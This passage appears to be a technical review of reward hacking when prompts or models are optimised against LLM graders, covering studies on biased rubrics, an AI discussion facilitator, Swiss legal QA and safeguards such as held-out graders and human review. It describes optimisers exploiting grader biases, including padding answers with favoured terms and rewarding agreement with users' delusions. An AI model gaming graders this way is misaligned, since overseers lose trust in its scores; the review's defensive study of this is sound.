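Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something. They didn't test this by changing the weights. If the explanation is right, it matters for anyone who builds a rubric from critiques, since reviewers such as Carter often write about what an output lacked. Unless reviewers also object to padding and false additions, the rubric will contain nothing to discourage either.

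In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave graders known biases. In each of eight set-ups, answers earned a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. In six of them, the total score kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. A model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 42.8 before any training.

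Models discovered a bias sooner if the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. Reviewers' own biases may often be of this kind. For instance, a reviewer who trusts detailed queries probably does so because good queries are often detailed.

Optimisation can also exploit graders that compare explanations with human critiques. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of prompt optimisation for contract review. Human reviewers had marked clauses as acceptable or not and written their reasons, and a grader checked whether the system's reasons matched theirs. The grader favoured certain terms, and the optimiser exploited this by instructing the system to use them in every explanation. The share of matching reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding faulty clauses did not improve.

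In another of Wahi's cases, a software error labelled a clause as acceptable when the reviewer had written that it wasn't. Because of the wrong label, the optimiser treated the system's correct objection to missing tax terms as a mistake and deleted the tax rules from the prompt. Checking each label against its critique could have caught the error. These cases are one practitioner's reports from small test sets, so they show that such failures can happen but not how often.

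### GUIDE: a bad rubric becomes a bad rule

Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, optimised a model that facilitates text discussions among three people. After each message, the model decides whether to speak and what to say. The researchers first collected 432 conversations led by a model with expert-written prompts, along with the participants' ratings and comments. A program then built a "playbook" of rules from nothing, repeating these steps:

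1. A model reads some of the conversations and the participants' feedback, and draws lessons from them.
2. Another model edits the playbook.
3. A grader compares what the facilitator would do under the new playbook with what it would do under the old one.
4. A model turns the new playbook's losses, and the grader's reasons for them, into lessons for the next round.

With its first rubric, the grader agreed with human annotators at a kappa of only 0.29. When the program learned from this grader, the playbook gained a rule to intervene each time participants had sent a fixed number of messages, which no annotator had endorsed. Random grading errors would partly cancel out over many comparisons, but a consistent bias pushes the playbook in the same direction every round.

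To improve the rubric, Liu and colleagues chose 50 decision points, 42 where the facilitator had spoken and eight where it had stayed silent. At each one, annotators chose between two actions without knowing which facilitator had produced them, and could explain their choice in notes. Twenty annotators judged ten points each, so every point received four votes. Three votes made a majority, and a 2–2 split counted as a tie.

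The researchers then studied where the grader and the annotators agreed and disagreed. They noticed that annotators first considered the state of the conversation, such as whether it was productive, confused or stalled. The revised rubric makes the grader identify this state before it evaluates either action. It also caps the score of a message that misdescribes the discussion or takes a side.

The revised rubric reached a kappa of 0.70 and matched the annotators' result on 40 of the 50 points. The annotators had split evenly on all of the other ten. But Liu and colleagues report this agreement over the same 50 points and describe no held-out set, so they seem to have tested the rubric on the cases they used to revise it. The true agreement is probably lower, and 50 points would give only a rough estimate anyway.

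The finished playbook had 53 rules. On 736 decision points from held-out conversations, the grader preferred the playbook's actions to those from the expert prompts 61.4% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. The same grader had guided the learning, so a playbook that exploited the grader's preferences would also have done well, even on new conversations.

This affects what we can conclude from the study about human feedback. A playbook built from the grader's comments alone scored only 0.6 points below one that also drew on participants' feedback, a difference that could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues point out that the test favoured the first playbook, because the same grader did the scoring.

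They then tried the playbook with 154 new groups. Participants reported less friction than those in the earlier groups (1.42 against 1.60 on a five-point scale) and felt slightly more comfortable speaking. The facilitator spoke 25% less often. But participants rated its contribution to the group's productivity 0.30 points lower. The new participants had expected less from an AI facilitator, which explains some of the gap, but about 0.2 points remained after adjusting for this.

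In a task about dividing money, the number of agreements that left some of it unallocated rose from 3 of 130 to 12 of 138. The researchers tested several outcomes, so this could be chance, but a facilitator that spoke up more might have caught these mistakes.

The grader judged each decision separately, so it never penalised the facilitator for being too quiet over a whole conversation. The annotators judged single decisions too, so even perfect agreement with them wouldn't have revealed the problem. They had also seen only eight points where the facilitator stayed silent, but it stayed silent at half of the 736 points in the later test.

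### Strict and lenient graders

One way to look for exploitation is to score the optimised system with a grader that didn't guide it. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with open-ended questions from Swiss law exams. The researchers used ProTeGi to rewrite the prompts of four models for six rounds. They took feedback from 60 questions and used another 240 to choose which prompt to keep. A lenient grader, Qwen3-32B, guided half the runs, and a strict one, DeepSeek-V3, guided the rest.

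Both graders then scored the final prompts on 2,541 new questions. The table shows the gains over the benchmark's original prompt, in points out of 100.

| Model answering | Lenient-guided, lenient scores | Lenient-guided, strict scores | Strict-guided, strict scores | Strict-guided, lenient scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.45 | 7.17 | 3.40 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.20 | 3.50 | 2.79 | 1.00 |
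| gpt-oss-120b | 6.51 | 3.92 | 4.72 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.74 | 12.06 | 5.97 | 5.77 |

Every prompt also raised scores from the grader it wasn't developed with. Prompts developed with the lenient grader transferred better, gaining 3.50 to 12.06 points from the strict grader, while those developed with the strict grader gained 1.00 to 5.77 points from the lenient one. For three of the four models, the strict grader scored the lenient grader's prompts higher than its own.

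Elganayni and colleagues think the strict grader's feedback led to rules that were too specific. One prompt optimised with that feedback includes detailed instructions about the taxation of general partnerships, which are useless for most law questions. Another tells the model not to stray from "defamation under Art. 303" of the Swiss Criminal Code. Article 303 covers false accusation and defamation is in Article 173, an error that a Swiss lawyer reading the prompt would probably notice.

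The researchers recommend optimising with lenient graders, but the evidence is limited. They used only two graders, which differ in much more than strictness, and appear to have run the optimisation only once for each combination of model and grader. Another run could have produced a noticeably better or worse prompt.

A gain that transfers to a second grader is unlikely to come entirely from a quirk of the first, but it can still come from a weakness that both graders share, such as a preference for longer answers. Elganayni and colleagues read the answers to ten questions with especially large gains and found the new ones more detailed and legally plausible. All of the improved answers were also longer. These ten questions had notably weak original answers, so they are poor evidence about the typical gain.

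An improvement on one grader may be real even if it doesn't show up on another. For example, a grader built without Carter's critiques may not give a query a higher score for using a ten-hour time range, even though that range helps Honeycomb's users.

### Testing with a grader and reviewers outside the search

A separate grader can show when to stop training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a model with a cheap grader and had a stronger one from another company score it every 20 steps. The stronger grader cost about 20 times as much per token, which is affordable for occasional checks. In the medical test, both scores rose until about step 240. The stronger grader's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the cheap grader's kept rising to 72%. A fixed difference in strictness wouldn't explain the fall, because both scores would then have kept rising.

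Once a team uses the second grader to decide when to stop, the team is optimising against that grader too, so the final test needs fresh human review. Reviewers should compare outputs from the old and new systems without knowing which is which. Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest showing reviewers the rubric only after they have said which output they would rather have. For a system that holds conversations, the GUIDE study is a reason to have reviewers judge whole conversations as well as single replies.

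Using several graders during optimisation is not an easy substitute. In the legal study, optimising one model's prompt against the lowest of several graders' scores raised that score by only 0.79 points. The resulting prompt scored 0.99 points higher than the original with the lenient grader but 0.78 points lower with the strict grader.

### Limiting the search

The safe amount of search depends on how much evidence the grader is based on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the true gain:

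gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here σ is the spread in the outputs' true quality, and *K* is the amount of search, measured by *d*² in Gao and colleagues' formula. *M* is the number of human comparisons, and *p* is the share of possible outputs that are relevant to a given request. With 100 relevant comparisons (*pM* = 100), the logarithm is 5.3, so searching beyond about 550 candidates can't raise the ceiling. With 10,000 relevant comparisons, the ceiling would be only 37% higher.

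The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, but those used reward models trained on preferences, with another model serving as the true standard. A critique can contain far more information than a comparison, so the numbers don't apply directly to a grader built from critiques. The general advice still seems sound, so a team with 30 records should try a few candidate prompts and stop, while a team with thousands can search for longer.

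There are several ways to restrain optimisation against a grader. Gao and colleagues found that penalising a model for moving far from its starting point had the same effect on true quality as stopping early. Yang and colleagues instead left out a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so the model couldn't rely on any one of them. For the largest model they trained, leaving out about half slowed the decline in the stronger grader's scores but didn't prevent it. Late in training, those scores were 2 points higher on medical questions and 7 points higher on science questions than when training used every criterion.

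Wahi limited how many instructions and examples the optimiser could add in each round. Fixed software checks could also reject a change that the reviewing model had approved. In about 50 rounds, the safeguards blocked or reversed 13 changes, six of them because the pass rate had fallen. Wahi also recommends including a test case that a system could pass only by finding the answers, so that the team can tell from a perfect score that this has happened.

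### Reading the optimised prompt

A reviewer can read a new prompt, unlike a change to a model's weights. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* tests how much this helps, using GEPA on three tasks with flawed rewards. One reward favoured agreeing with a user's delusions, but only if the user seemed to trust AI. Prompts that often led the model to exploit the reward usually described the strategy in plain words. Removing those instructions while keeping the useful advice reduced the exploitation and raised the true score.

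Removing exploits from the prompts was easier in the experiment than it would be in practice. The model that edited the prompts knew which exploit to remove, and in most runs the researchers had told the optimiser to look for exploits, which may have made it describe them more openly. A few prompts caused exploitation indirectly. A fault that the model already has also need not appear in the prompt.

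Long prompts are harder to check because they often contain instructions that make no difference. The researchers could often shorten them considerably without lowering the score. A reviewer can then ask whether they would have written each remaining rule or could defend it to a user.

GUIDE's rule about fixed intervals would fail that test immediately. The later playbook's excessive silence would be harder to spot because it came from many rules that each look sensible, such as waiting while people are exchanging messages quickly. People can only catch an effect like that by seeing what the system does.

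### Writing new critiques

*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training begins. This is worth doing, but some defects become visible only after an optimiser has exploited them. In the best-of-*n* example, a reviewer who read 30 ordinary queries would have only a 26% chance of seeing an overrated one. If the reviewer instead read 30 queries that the grader had each picked as the best of ten, the chance would be 95%. Optimisation makes the grader's rare errors common, and therefore easy to find by reading the new outputs.

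The reviewer should therefore label and critique a random sample of the optimised system's outputs, as well as some that the grader scored very highly. The team can add each overrated output, with its label and critique, to the grader's prompt, or use it to write a new criterion for the rubric. Scores from the old and revised graders aren't comparable, so the team should score the system's original and optimised prompts with the revised grader before deciding whether the optimised one is better.
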